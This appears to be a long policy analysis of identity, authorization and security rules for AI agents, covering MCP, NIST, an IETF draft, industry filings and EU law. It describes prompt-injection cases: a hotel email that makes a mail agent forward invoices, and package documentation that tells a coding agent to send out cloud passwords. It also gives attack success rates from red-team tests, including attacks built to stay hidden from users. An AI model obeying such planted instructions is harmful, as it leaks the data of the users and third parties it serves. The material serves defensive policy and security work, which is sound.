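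If the accounts server needs another service, such as payroll, to finish the job, it must not forward the token it received. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that it exchange that token at the authorization server for a new one that payroll accepts. Within a single system made of many small programs, they recommend transaction tokens, each valid for one transaction with fixed details. Someone who finds such a token in a crash report cannot use it to change the amount from €412 to €4,120.

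Two weaknesses remain on the client's side. The first is that MCP access tokens are normally bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it at the server it was issued for until it expires. NIST points to Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension in which the client also signs each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. The second is that a client ID metadata document describes an application rather than a particular agent. If the manager runs a travel agent and a hiring agent in the same application, both may present the same identifier, and then no one can tell from the accounts server's log which agent filed the claim.

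### NIST's concept paper and its six standards

NIST's work on agent identity and authorization is separate from the January request, which had set authentication flaws aside. It is led by the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. On 5 February 2026 the centre opened a concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes applying existing identity standards to agents and names six under consideration.

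| Standard | Use for agents | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Finding and calling tools | Agentic AI Foundation |
| OAuth 2.0/2.1 and extensions | Granting limited access through tokens | IETF |
| OpenID Connect | Confirming who the user is, on top of OAuth | OpenID Foundation |
| SPIFFE and its software, SPIRE | Giving a running program an identity it can prove | Cloud Native Computing Foundation |
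| SCIM | Creating, updating and removing identities across systems | IETF |
| Next Generation Access Control | Deciding access from attributes of users, data and policies | INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards |

NIST maintains none of the six, although Next Generation Access Control grew out of its research. It would instead contribute guidelines to apply on top of them: SP 800-63 on digital identity, SP 800-207 on zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the company network), and IR 8587 on protecting tokens. The six do different jobs, and several depend on one another, as MCP does on OAuth. When the manager leaves the company, SCIM could remove the agent's identity from the mailbox, the accounts server and the booking system together, which MCP's authorization rules do not cover. An administrator would otherwise have to find each refresh token.

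The project would at first cover only agents that a company runs on its own systems, because the company has more control and visibility there. It would start with three possible uses: office work, security monitoring and software development. Agents from untrusted outside sources would wait for a later phase. Booth and colleagues also exclude systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions.

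A guide for single companies covers only part of how people use MCP, which was also designed for connections between parties with no existing relationship, and those are harder to secure. When the manager's agent calls the manager's own accounts server, one employer controls both ends and can issue every identity, but a hotel has no say over how the agent logs in to its booking site. NIST acknowledged in August that a business dealing with consumers' agents may struggle even to tell an agent from a person, particularly if the consumer has handed over a password. The FIDO Alliance is in the early stages of developing ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity.

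One of the paper's aims is to create "relationships and mechanisms to provide feedback to standards development entities". This could be useful because a laboratory that connects several vendors' products through MCP may discover faults that no vendor would notice alone, such as one vendor's server still accepting a token after another vendor's system has cancelled it. But the paper does not name a recipient for the feedback or set a procedure for delivering it. If the fault were in MCP, somebody would still have to write a proposal and find a sponsor for it.

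Booth and colleagues ask readers whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task. They also ask how an organisation can give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and whether the user is entitled to see data that an agent has combined from several sources. Finally, they ask what helps to prevent prompt injection and what limits the damage afterwards.

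The NCCoE received over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says the centre has since released a summary of the responses on a new website and replaced fixed comment periods with continuous feedback. The practice guide has not yet been published, and in November the centre was still inviting views on whether a demonstration was the best output.

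### NIST's advice in August and October

The August post is the project's first substantial advice. NIST drew its topics from comments on the concept paper and from meetings with companies. The post lists five bad habits: the shared passwords, long-lived keys and local accounts described above, plus overly broad access and excessive reliance on human approval.

NIST warns that moving from API keys to OAuth does not by itself solve the problem of broad access. OAuth permissions are often coarse, such as "read and write all files", and an agent with a loosely worded task may try approaches that no employee would. For example, an agent might accidentally delete a database while tidying up, which a person with the same permission seldom does. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets the client ask for a specific action, such as one payment of a given amount to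 a given account.

NIST cautions against asking users for approval too often. It compares frequent requests to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one to make them stop. A user who is asked about every step learns to click "allow", contrary to the common assumption that asking the user makes an agent safer. NIST also discusses elicitation, an MCP feature through which the user supplies further information during a task. Elicitation can keep the work on track, but a program could use it to ask for a password, which would bring back the credential sharing that OAuth was supposed to end. MCP's specification already warns developers not to use elicitation for sensitive information, and NIST endorses that warning and repeats it to a wider audience.

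On 15 September, less than three weeks after the post, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines are not specific to agents.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post, followed on 27 October. Three of its four authors, Harold Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo, had also written the concept paper, so the posts and the planned guide come from largely the same small team. The post's title shares a term with work at the IETF.

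### The IETF draft and the term it shares with NIST

In July 2026 six engineers, including Parecki and Campbell, issued the third revision of an internet-draft called draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. They came from Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Internet-drafts carry no endorsement from the IETF and expire after six months unless renewed. This one is intended to be informational, so it would not become an internet standard even if the IETF published it.

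Kasselman and colleagues set out how to combine existing mechanisms, which they complain many teams are reinventing, and propose no new protocol. They treat an agent as a workload (a running program) that happens to consult a language model. Programs have had identities for years through SPIFFE and the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), so agents can use the same mechanisms.

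Some of the draft's rules are stricter than MCP's. Each agent must have exactly one identifier and credentials that prove it controls that identifier. The credentials must carry an expiry time and should be short-lived. The language model must never have access to them. In the expense example, the model produces text that names a tool and an amount, and ordinary software adds the token. An attacker who takes over the model through a prompt injection cannot make it print the token, because the token was never in its input.

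The draft calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity, for the reasons NIST gives. One author works at OpenAI, but authorship does not commit an employer to anything. OpenAI still required API keys for most direct access to its models when the OpenID Foundation wrote to NIST in March.

The draft and NIST emphasise different aspects of human approval. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click inside the agent's own window as authorization, since the agent's software controls that window. The approval has to go through the authorization server, which might send a notification to the manager's phone. This makes each approval more trustworthy but also more of a nuisance, and NIST is concerned that people stop reading such notifications. An organisation could follow both by sending phone notifications only for a few serious actions. Kasselman and colleagues admit that the protocol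 they suggest for approval through the authorization server does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task.

Kasselman and colleagues define an "Agent Identity Management System" as a conceptual model consisting of the functions needed to establish, maintain and evaluate an agent's identity and permissions. It has eight components, from identifiers and credentials at the bottom to monitoring, policy and compliance at the top. They state that the term does not refer to a single product and that one or more systems may perform these functions. NIST's October title uses the term in the plural, for systems that somebody designs. A company could satisfy the draft's definition by connecting a login service, a logging tool and a policy engine that it already owns, but a buyer who had seen the term only in NIST's title might reasonably look for a single product.

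The draft used the term three months before NIST's post, but that is weak evidence that NIST borrowed it. "Identity management system" is an old industry phrase, and two groups writing about agents could easily put the same word in front of it. NIST's August post recommends WIMSE, transaction tokens and several other IETF specifications by name but does not mention this draft. The two clearly share sources, since both build on OAuth and SPIFFE, and both call for short-lived credentials that belong to the agent.

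They also leave open how to decide which permissions an agent needs. NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect a planning step to translate it into a list of permissions, but their draft excludes the method of translation from its scope, along with the format of access policies and the criteria for compliance. The draft therefore explains in detail how a developer can request a permission but gives almost no guidance on deciding which permissions a task such as "sort out my travel expenses" requires.

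### Other industry guidance

The OpenID Foundation began work on this before NIST. In a white paper published in October 2025, its group on AI and identity found that existing standards were adequate for fairly simple agents inside one organisation but inadequate for agents that cross organisations or pass work to other agents. The foundation says its March 2026 filing builds on that analysis. The scope of NIST's project matches the white paper's division, including what existing standards already handle and excluding what they do not.

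The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, approved its own guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, on 20 March 2026, while NIST's concept paper was still open for comment. The guide comes from a working group on secure design patterns and calls its core principles "agentic identity imperatives". Like NIST's planned guide, it addresses people who design and run systems, and it places no obligation on people who write protocols.

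At the end of August 2026, a developer looking for guidance on agent identity could choose from MCP's specification, the IETF draft, NIST's first post, the coalition's guide and the OpenID Foundation's papers. These sources overlap heavily, partly because the same companies, and sometimes the same people, contribute to several of them. Agreement among them should therefore not be counted as five independent findings.

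The IETF continued the discussion in San Francisco in November. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a session on recording delegation, called AUDIT. AUDIT was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject merits a working group. Flanagan thinks most of the problems are old ones that agents make faster and larger. She also asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. The token in the expense example contains an identifier for the manager. If every service received the same identifier, they could compare records and reconstruct the manager's day. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping personal information in tokens to a minimum, which helps, but their audit rules also require a record of the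 person behind each action.

### A valid identity does not stop prompt injection

If a company follows all of this advice and its mail agent obeys the hidden instruction in the hotel's email, the mail server will still forward the invoices, because the agent's token is valid. Under the draft's audit rules, the log would correctly record the agent's identifier, the manager it acted for, the mailbox, the action, the time and the decision to allow it. The log would help investigators afterwards, but the server could not have detected the problem from those details at the time.

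Several readers made this objection beneath NIST's August post. One wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) applies the point to the whole effort to build an identity layer for agents on the web, where a site that learns who is asking will still have to decide whether to let them in. Identity is still useful, because a company cannot restrict or shut off one agent unless it can tell that agent from the others. But identity rules cannot establish whether an instruction came from the manager or from the hotel, because the language model receives both as text.

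How often the attack works depends largely on the model. An early government measurement came in January 2025 from the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, which tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time. New attacks, which the institute developed with its British counterpart specifically for this model, reached 81%. The institute also repeated each attack 25 times, since an attacker can try more than once, and average success over five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, but an agent that passes a fixed list of known attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

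*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer across 41 scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly harder to fool.

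These rates are far below those of January 2025, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. The competition required concealment, and its total includes clumsy attempts as well as expert ones. Newer models have also replaced most of the 13 models. A low rate is still not very reassuring when attempts are so easy to repeat. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 emails, and one with an 8.5% rate would need only eight. Real attempts are not independent. In the 2025 test, 25 independent tries at 57% would almost always have included a success, but the measured figure was 80%, presumably because the model consistently resisted some tasks. The number of emails needed could therefore be higher than 140, or much lower for an attacker with a technique that works. Some techniques in the competition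 worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies.

### What falls to model developers and deployers

Only the model's developer can train it to give less weight to instructions that appear inside an email or a web page. The seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models in the competition suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal. Customers cannot see how well a model resists such instructions, so developers also need to test against people who adapt their attacks, and to publish attack success rates for both single and repeated attempts. Neither MCP nor the IETF draft requires any of this, because both govern messages between programs, and those messages do not show how resistant a model is.

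The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, has to assume that some attack will eventually succeed and has to limit what that attack can do. Most of the identity measures help with this. A read-only token would have stopped the forwarding, and an agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment with few connections, cannot reach files outside it. NIST recommends sandboxes or similar hardening for agents on employees' computers. The IETF draft also lets services subscribe to security warnings, so that when one service detects a compromised agent, the others cancel its access without waiting for the token to expire.

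Restricting permissions is not enough when the agent's job needs both reading and sending. The most promising item in NIST's concept paper for that case is tracking data flows, which Booth and colleagues list as an area to explore. If the system records that an agent has just read a message from outside the company, a policy can require approval before the same agent sends attachments to a new address. The rule does not depend on recognising the attack, so it works against new wording. It would also interrupt legitimate work, such as replying to a new customer with a price list, and each interruption adds to the approval fatigue that NIST warns about. The right threshold depends on what the agent can reach and how much harm a mistake would do, which are known to the deployer but not to a protocol's maintainers.

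## The view that industry should write the requirements and government advise

The people who build and run an agent best know the details that determine how tightly it should be restricted. The main American technology trade associations make the same point about agent security in general. They want companies to write the detailed requirements, mostly in standards bodies and protocol foundations, while government states the results it wants, supports testing and gives advice. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told NIST in March that government should act as "a facilitator rather than a rigid regulator".

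### The basis in US law and policy

The U.S. *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* supports this view. It requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. An agency may use other standards if compliance would be unlawful or impractical, but its head must then send an explanation to the White House Office of Management and Budget, which must summarise these explanations for Congress every year.

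In Circular A-119, OMB (2016) explains how to apply the Act. A standards body qualifies if its process is open to interested parties, no single interest dominates, participants have time to review drafts and object, they can appeal on procedural grounds, and the body seeks general agreement. If such a body is likely to publish a suitable standard in time, an agency should join the work, or at least follow it, instead of writing its own standard. Agency staff may vote and chair committees on the same terms as other members, though they should avoid even the appearance of undue influence.

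It is doubtful that MCP's process meets this definition. Anyone can propose a change, but employees of the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members hold most of the votes, and the two Lead Maintainers have a veto. The companies could reply that they compete with one another and so are not a single interest. MCP may not need to meet the definition, because under the Circular, agencies that find no workable consensus standard should consider other standards that are widely used and meet their needs before turning to one of their own. OMB kept this flexibility partly because commenters wanted it for emerging technologies.

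The Circular also favours performance standards, which state a result and leave the method open. For example, a performance standard could require that a stolen token be useless to the thief. A rule that every client must use DPoP, the OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key, specifies the method and would need rewriting if a better method appeared.

The trade associations' position goes further than the Act or the Circular. Both bind agencies, not companies, and mainly concern the choice of technical means. OMB states that agencies keep their legal powers to decide what risk is acceptable and what level of protection to require. A regulator with authority over medical software could therefore require a hospital's agent to resist prompt injection to a stated degree and still comply with the Circular, as long as the regulator considered a consensus standard for the test method.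 Congress has also told NIST to write some standards itself, notably those for federal agencies' own information systems.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST applied the policy to agents on 17 February 2026, when its centre for AI standards launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* justifies the initiative by citing the risk of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if people cannot rely on agents or connect them to one another. To reduce that risk, NIST supports industry-led standards and protocols. The announcement also lists "cementing U.S. dominance" as an aim, which may make the results harder to promote as neutral international standards.

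The initiative has three lines of work. NIST supports industry-led standards by hosting technical meetings, looking for gaps in existing standards and writing voluntary guidelines to inform the companies that fill those gaps. It also works with other agencies to maintain American leadership in international standards bodies. It supports open protocols by looking for barriers to compatibility, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects. The research programme studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security evaluations for protocol developers and customers who want to compare products.

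The evaluations are probably the hardest part for industry to replace. A company can test its own agent, but customers have good reason to distrust a comparison that one competitor publishes about the others.

In March the White House asked Congress to take a similar approach. ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026) quotes the recommendation that "Congress should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". The framework would rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards, so a bank that uses agents would still answer to its banking supervisors. ANSI, the private institute that holds the American vote on international standards, has an obvious interest in that advice.

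### Why the builders should draft

The trade associations' most basic argument is that industry has the knowledge needed to write the requirements. TechNet (2026), a network of technology CEOs and senior executives, told NIST that developers are finding many of the most effective safeguards by deploying agents, attacking them and correcting them. Nobody could have listed those safeguards in advance. CCIA likewise wrote that useful best practice requires consulting the people who design and operate the systems.

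The filings contain examples of this kind of knowledge. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, urged NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers for isolating an agent. Containers on one computer share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let an agent out of its container, whereas each virtual machine has its own core. The advice is sound, but NIST had already described this risk in a 2017 guide to container security. Companies know more than government about how agents behave inside each kind of isolation, how much the isolation slows them down, and how much it costs.

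MCP's history gives the argument mixed support. The developers who wrote its March 2025 authorization rules knew how to build the protocol but did not get its security right. However, an industry process allowed criticism from an outside expert, Aaron Parecki of Okta, to help change the rules within three months.

The associations also argue that a single shared specification prevents fragmentation. TechNet wrote that organisations already face different identity systems from different vendors, which makes agents more expensive to connect, leaves uneven audit records and slows the response to an incident. If the United States, the EU and Japan each wrote their own rule for how an agent identifies itself, a hotel's booking site might have to support three methods, each with its own code, and an attacker could look for the weakest. TechNet asked NIST to bring together companies, standards bodies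 and foreign partners to prevent this.

This is a good argument for having one specification, whoever writes it, but a shared specification can also spread an omission. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, a filing from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) point out that the Agent2Agent protocol protects the connection between two agents but verifies nothing about the agents themselves, so neither can check who built the other, which model it runs or how its software is put together. Hayum and colleagues regard basic identity verification as a minimum that industry has yet to build, and ask NIST's centre to help develop open standards for it. Industry would still do much of the drafting under their proposal, but it would depend on government to raise a requirement that industry has neglected.

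The trade associations' strongest argument is about timing. TechNet warned that mandates that come too early could lock in particular security methods before anyone knows which work best. If NIST had copied MCP's authorization rules into a guideline in April 2025, federal agencies might have built a token service into every server just as the protocol moved to separate token services. They would then have had to choose between the guideline and the current protocol.

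A rule that states a result is much less likely to become outdated than one that specifies a method. "A token for one server must not work at another" would have been correct in April 2025 and still is. TechNet accepts this distinction and proposes results that NIST could specify now, including preventing unauthorised use of tools, limiting each agent to the access it needs, keeping records of its actions and making it possible to undo them.

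### What the trade associations asked for

In its filing, TechNet asked NIST to develop benchmarks and test methods, fund research on prompt injection, support large simulated environments for testing and add agents to its main guidance documents. It also wanted NIST to build on principles from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group that published a guide on agent identity later in March. CCIA asked for open-source evaluation tools and offered the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect as a model. Both associations proposed that federal agencies use their purchasing power to favour products with security built in from the start.

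BSA, an association of business software companies, wanted NIST to encourage research and standards on the unsolved problems. BSA (2026) describes its position as modernising traditional defences without replacing them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA asked NIST to study how to verify agents' identity and how to use "cryptographic chains of custody", which are tamper-evident records of what each agent had permission to do. Such a record could show that the manager in the earlier example approved the expense claim but did not approve forwarding ten invoices.

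Wallsten and Oh Lam's digest lists the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) among the groups that wanted voluntary guidance and additions to NIST's existing frameworks. About a month before the deadline for comments on agents, ITI had also commented on a draft NIST profile applying the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026) reports that ITI wanted the profile to include more guidance on agents and risk management. So at least one association that opposes mandates thought NIST had written too little on the subject.

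Almost everyone asked NIST to extend its existing documents. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the telecommunications association USTelecom and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all did so. They had in mind documents such as SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls; the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks from AI; the Cybersecurity Framework, which does the same for computer security; and SP 800-218A, on developing AI models securely.

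An overlay is one way to extend the catalogue. It selects the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explains how to adapt them. An overlay for agents could supplement AC-6, the control on limiting access, with CCIA's example that an agent whose task is to read reports should not be able to change or delete them. A company that already follows AC-6 would have to adjust its existing permissions but would not need a second compliance programme.

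However, extending the old frameworks will take more than new examples, and the commenters Riggs and colleagues summarised largely accepted this. BSA told NIST that the way agents move between tools makes fixed policies hard to enforce, and that rule-based controls are poorly suited to agents' unpredictable behaviour.

The associations' request would change little. Government would keep writing organisational controls such as AC-6, and companies would keep writing protocol features such as MCP's token rules. The associations mainly oppose government moving into protocol design or making its guidance compulsory.

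TechNet and CCIA both praise aviation as a precedent, but it supports only the first of these objections. In TechNet's account, aviation regulators replaced uniform waivers with rules that depend on the risk of each operation and the operator's safety record. These rules specify required results and leave room for new designs, but they are law, and an aviation authority can ground an aircraft that fails to meet them. The precedent therefore supports binding performance requirements as much as flexible ones.

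A performance requirement also needs a test. TechNet suggests measuring resistance to prompt injection and the time an organisation takes to notice abnormal behaviour, but it sets no thresholds. The choice of attacks for the test could matter more than the threshold, so whoever chooses them would in effect be writing the requirement. The agent in the US government's January 2025 test would have met a requirement to resist 80% of attacks if assessed only with the existing test set, but would have failed it badly against the attacks written for its model.

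Some buyers of AI agents, as well as sellers, support voluntary guidance. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, whose members mostly buy agents, wanted "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples that each bank could adapt. Banks already have regulators to satisfy, so an example from NIST could help them show that they had acted responsibly. Other parts of industry want more detail. The OpenID Foundation asked for maximum token lifetimes, in minutes for most tasks, which is more specific than anything the trade associations proposed.

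### Who pays for an insecure agent

A company that sells an insecure agent does not pay for all the harm it causes. If the manager's agent forwards ten invoices to a criminal, the criminal may send the customers named on them convincing demands for payment into the wrong account. These customers did not choose the agent and have no contract with its maker. But the maker bears the full cost of delaying a release for another month of tests. Left to itself, it will tend to test less than everyone affected would want.

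*The Economics of Information Security* (2006), by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, compares how American and British banks handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks generally had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attributed this to staff becoming careless because they knew that complaints would not succeed. For agents, too, extra spending and expertise may not help much if somebody else bears the losses from failures.

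Supporters of industry-led requirements can answer that insecure products also hurt the seller. Many commenters told NIST that security concerns hold back the adoption of agents, so a safer product should win customers. CCIA adds that consumer protection law already covers unfair and deceptive practices involving AI, and that new laws should fill only demonstrated gaps. Government purchasing is another incentive, because a vendor that improves its product for federal agencies often sells the improved version to its other customers too.

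The argument about purchasing is the most convincing of these replies, since a large buyer can insist on seeing test results. The appeal to ordinary customers is weaker because they can rarely tell a secure agent from an insecure one. TechNet calls evaluation one of the most underdeveloped areas of agent security, and CCIA says current methods are in their infancy. Until those methods improve, a company that spends heavily on security will find it hard to prove that its product deserves a higher price. Market pressure is therefore weakest in the early period, when the associations ask for the most freedom.

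Hayum and colleagues expect that without mature security frameworks, organisations will either be too cautious to adopt agents or adopt them unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. Slow adoption would hurt companies that sell agents, which gives them a reason to act early, but unchecked adoption would let them profit for years while the risk built up for others.

### Entry barriers

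Security requirements can also protect established companies from new ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever identity design NIST chooses would become everyone's default, and they write that the same concern applies to certification schemes and compulsory enforcement software. They expect this effect even from voluntary guidance, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to adopt it.

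ACT | The App Association (2026), which represents small software companies, fears guidance that only very large firms can afford to follow. It told NIST that small firms often lose out to "program structures that assume hyperscale capacity", even where no rule excludes them. It cites the US Defense Department's cybersecurity certification, where high costs and a shortage of auditors have led some small suppliers to consider leaving the defence business. ACT's independence is open to question, as Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its funding. But the cost problem it describes is real, because a three-person company has nobody to spare for a long compliance questionnaire.

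ACT proposes making requirements depend on how much authority an agent has. Most developers would follow a short set of basic practices, with stricter ones for agents that have powerful permissions or operate in dangerous environments. An assessor would ask what the agent can do, how restricted its environment is, what tools and data it can reach, who oversees its serious actions and what documentation exists. An agent that arranges meetings would need far less paperwork than one that can move money, even if both ran on the same model.

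Wallsten and Oh Lam say that only ACT raised the issue of competition directly, but TechNet's filing also does so at some length. TechNet objects to "pay to play" identity, in which other services would trust an agent only if it had an expensive certificate, a licence or a place in a private registry. It would let agents present signed credentials voluntarily, and it wants safeguards to stop companies that carry internet traffic from blocking agents by default or charging the agents' developers for access.

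Wallsten and Oh Lam think a few firms are unlikely to capture the standards for now. The filings came from model developers, identity companies, cloud providers and makers of monitoring and isolation software, and Wallsten and Oh Lam think no single layer is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. The range of filers suggests that the market as a whole is not concentrated, but it is weaker evidence about each layer, because many kinds of company could file comments even if two firms dominated each kind. Concentration within a layer matters because a standard for agent identity, for example, would mainly affect the identity layer.

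Letting industry write the requirements would not remove the barrier either. A specification written by large companies can favor their products as much as one NIST selects, and only the highest-paying members of the Agentic AI Foundation have guaranteed board seats. OMB lets agencies count high fees and other obstacles to participation against a standard. It also lets them accept several standards for the same purpose to encourage competition. Accepting several standards for agent identity would prevent one company from owning the default, but each additional design would bring back some of the fragmentation that a shared specification was supposed to prevent. NIST could reduce this conflict by requiring the designs to exchange credentials in a common format, and the choice of format would then be the main decision affecting competition.

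### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the government went well beyond the mostly advisory role that the associations' view assumes. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

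These measures controlled who could use particular models, not how an MCP client requests a token or what an agent must record. The same legal tool would also be awkward to use against a protocol, because US export rules largely exempt freely available software and technical information, and MCP's specification and code are public. A company can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers within hours, but thousands of developers would still have copies of a withdrawn specification.

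The two kinds of decision also follow different procedures. NIST put the comments on agent security in a public docket and published a summary. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. A company that disagrees with a NIST guideline can argue against it in public and, unless it sells to the government, can usually ignore it, while a company facing an export restriction has to comply before arguing against it.

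The separation is less complete within the government. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the restrictions, and NIST's centre for AI standards has tested companies' models as well as advising on protocols. A company waiting for approval to release a model might hesitate to criticise a NIST draft, or might join a NIST project to stay on good terms with the department. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The trade associations' filings are not evidence either way, since they date from March, three months before the Commerce Department acted.

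## The view that law should set the requirements and standards bodies supply the means

Much of the harm from an insecure agent falls on people other than the company that sells it and the customers who buy it, and customers can rarely tell it from a secure one. The trade associations expect competition and government purchasing to ease both problems. Supporters of legislation doubt this. They want a legal duty to make products secure, and would leave standards bodies to work out how.

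The argument about customers goes back to a 1970 paper on used cars by the economist George Akerlof. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer only an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling. Anderson and Moore applied this to software in their 2006 article, with secure programs in place of good cars.

A legal minimum leaves the buyer less to judge, and fines make the vendor bear some of the cost it would otherwise pass on. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies this reasoning to nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The law firm Lewis Silkin traces the Act to public alarm about nursery cameras and other household products, and Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* lists clearer information for buyers among its aims. A manufacturer that breaches the main requirements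 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% for most breaches of its rules on high-risk AI systems.

Fines do not compensate the victims. Revised EU liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, make producers pay for damage caused by defective software even if nobody proves negligence. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost private data, not purely financial loss. If the manager's agent forwards ten invoices to a criminal and a customer then pays the criminal, the customer has to rely on other laws.

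The trade associations disagree with this view mainly about whether the results government specifies should be compulsory. TechNet also wanted government to specify results and leave the methods open, and company employees draft much of the technical text in Europe too.

### From a legal duty to a harmonised standard

The EU has regulated products this way since the 1980s. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith et al., 2026) puts the number of regulations and directives that use the method at more than 70, on products from toys to pressure vessels. The method also applies to the security of AI systems.

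1. The European Parliament and the Council write an essential requirement into law. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names no protocol or test.
2. The European Commission sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations, which may refuse it. Its request for the AI Act, M/613, covers cybersecurity along with subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.
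3. A technical committee drafts the standard. Here it is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC with more than 1,000 experts in five working groups. Its draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, went out for public comment in May 2026. If the national standards bodies approve the final text, members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, must adopt it unaltered.
4. The Commission checks that the standard does what it requested and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard.
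5. The law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirement, but only as far as the standard covers it.

A provider may ignore the standard, but must then document another way of meeting the requirement. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 amendments, providers of biometric systems must also bring in an independent assessor if they do not fully apply the harmonised standards. Providers of most other stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards, so for them the presumption of conformity is merely convenient and protects them in disputes.

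The Commission can also take over the drafting if standards bodies fail to deliver. Under Article 41 it may adopt "common specifications" if they refuse a request, miss the deadline, neglect fundamental rights or deliver something other than what it requested, provided that it also expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. A provider that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is at least as good. The Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a harmonised standard on the same subject.

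Standards bodies have so far delivered late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into other products will apply from 2 August 2028.

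### One coding agent under two laws

Suppose a company sells a coding agent as an extension for a code editor. The agent reads a task, writes code, installs packages from the internet, runs tests and submits the result to the customer's code repository. An attacker publishes a useful package whose documentation contains a hidden instruction to copy the customer's cloud passwords to an outside address.

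The CRA applies because the extension is software that customers install and that connects to a network. From 11 December 2027, the maker will have to design the product securely, ship it with secure default settings, list its components and handle vulnerabilities, generally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. If the company offered the same agent only through a website, the CRA might not apply, according to Nannini and colleagues.

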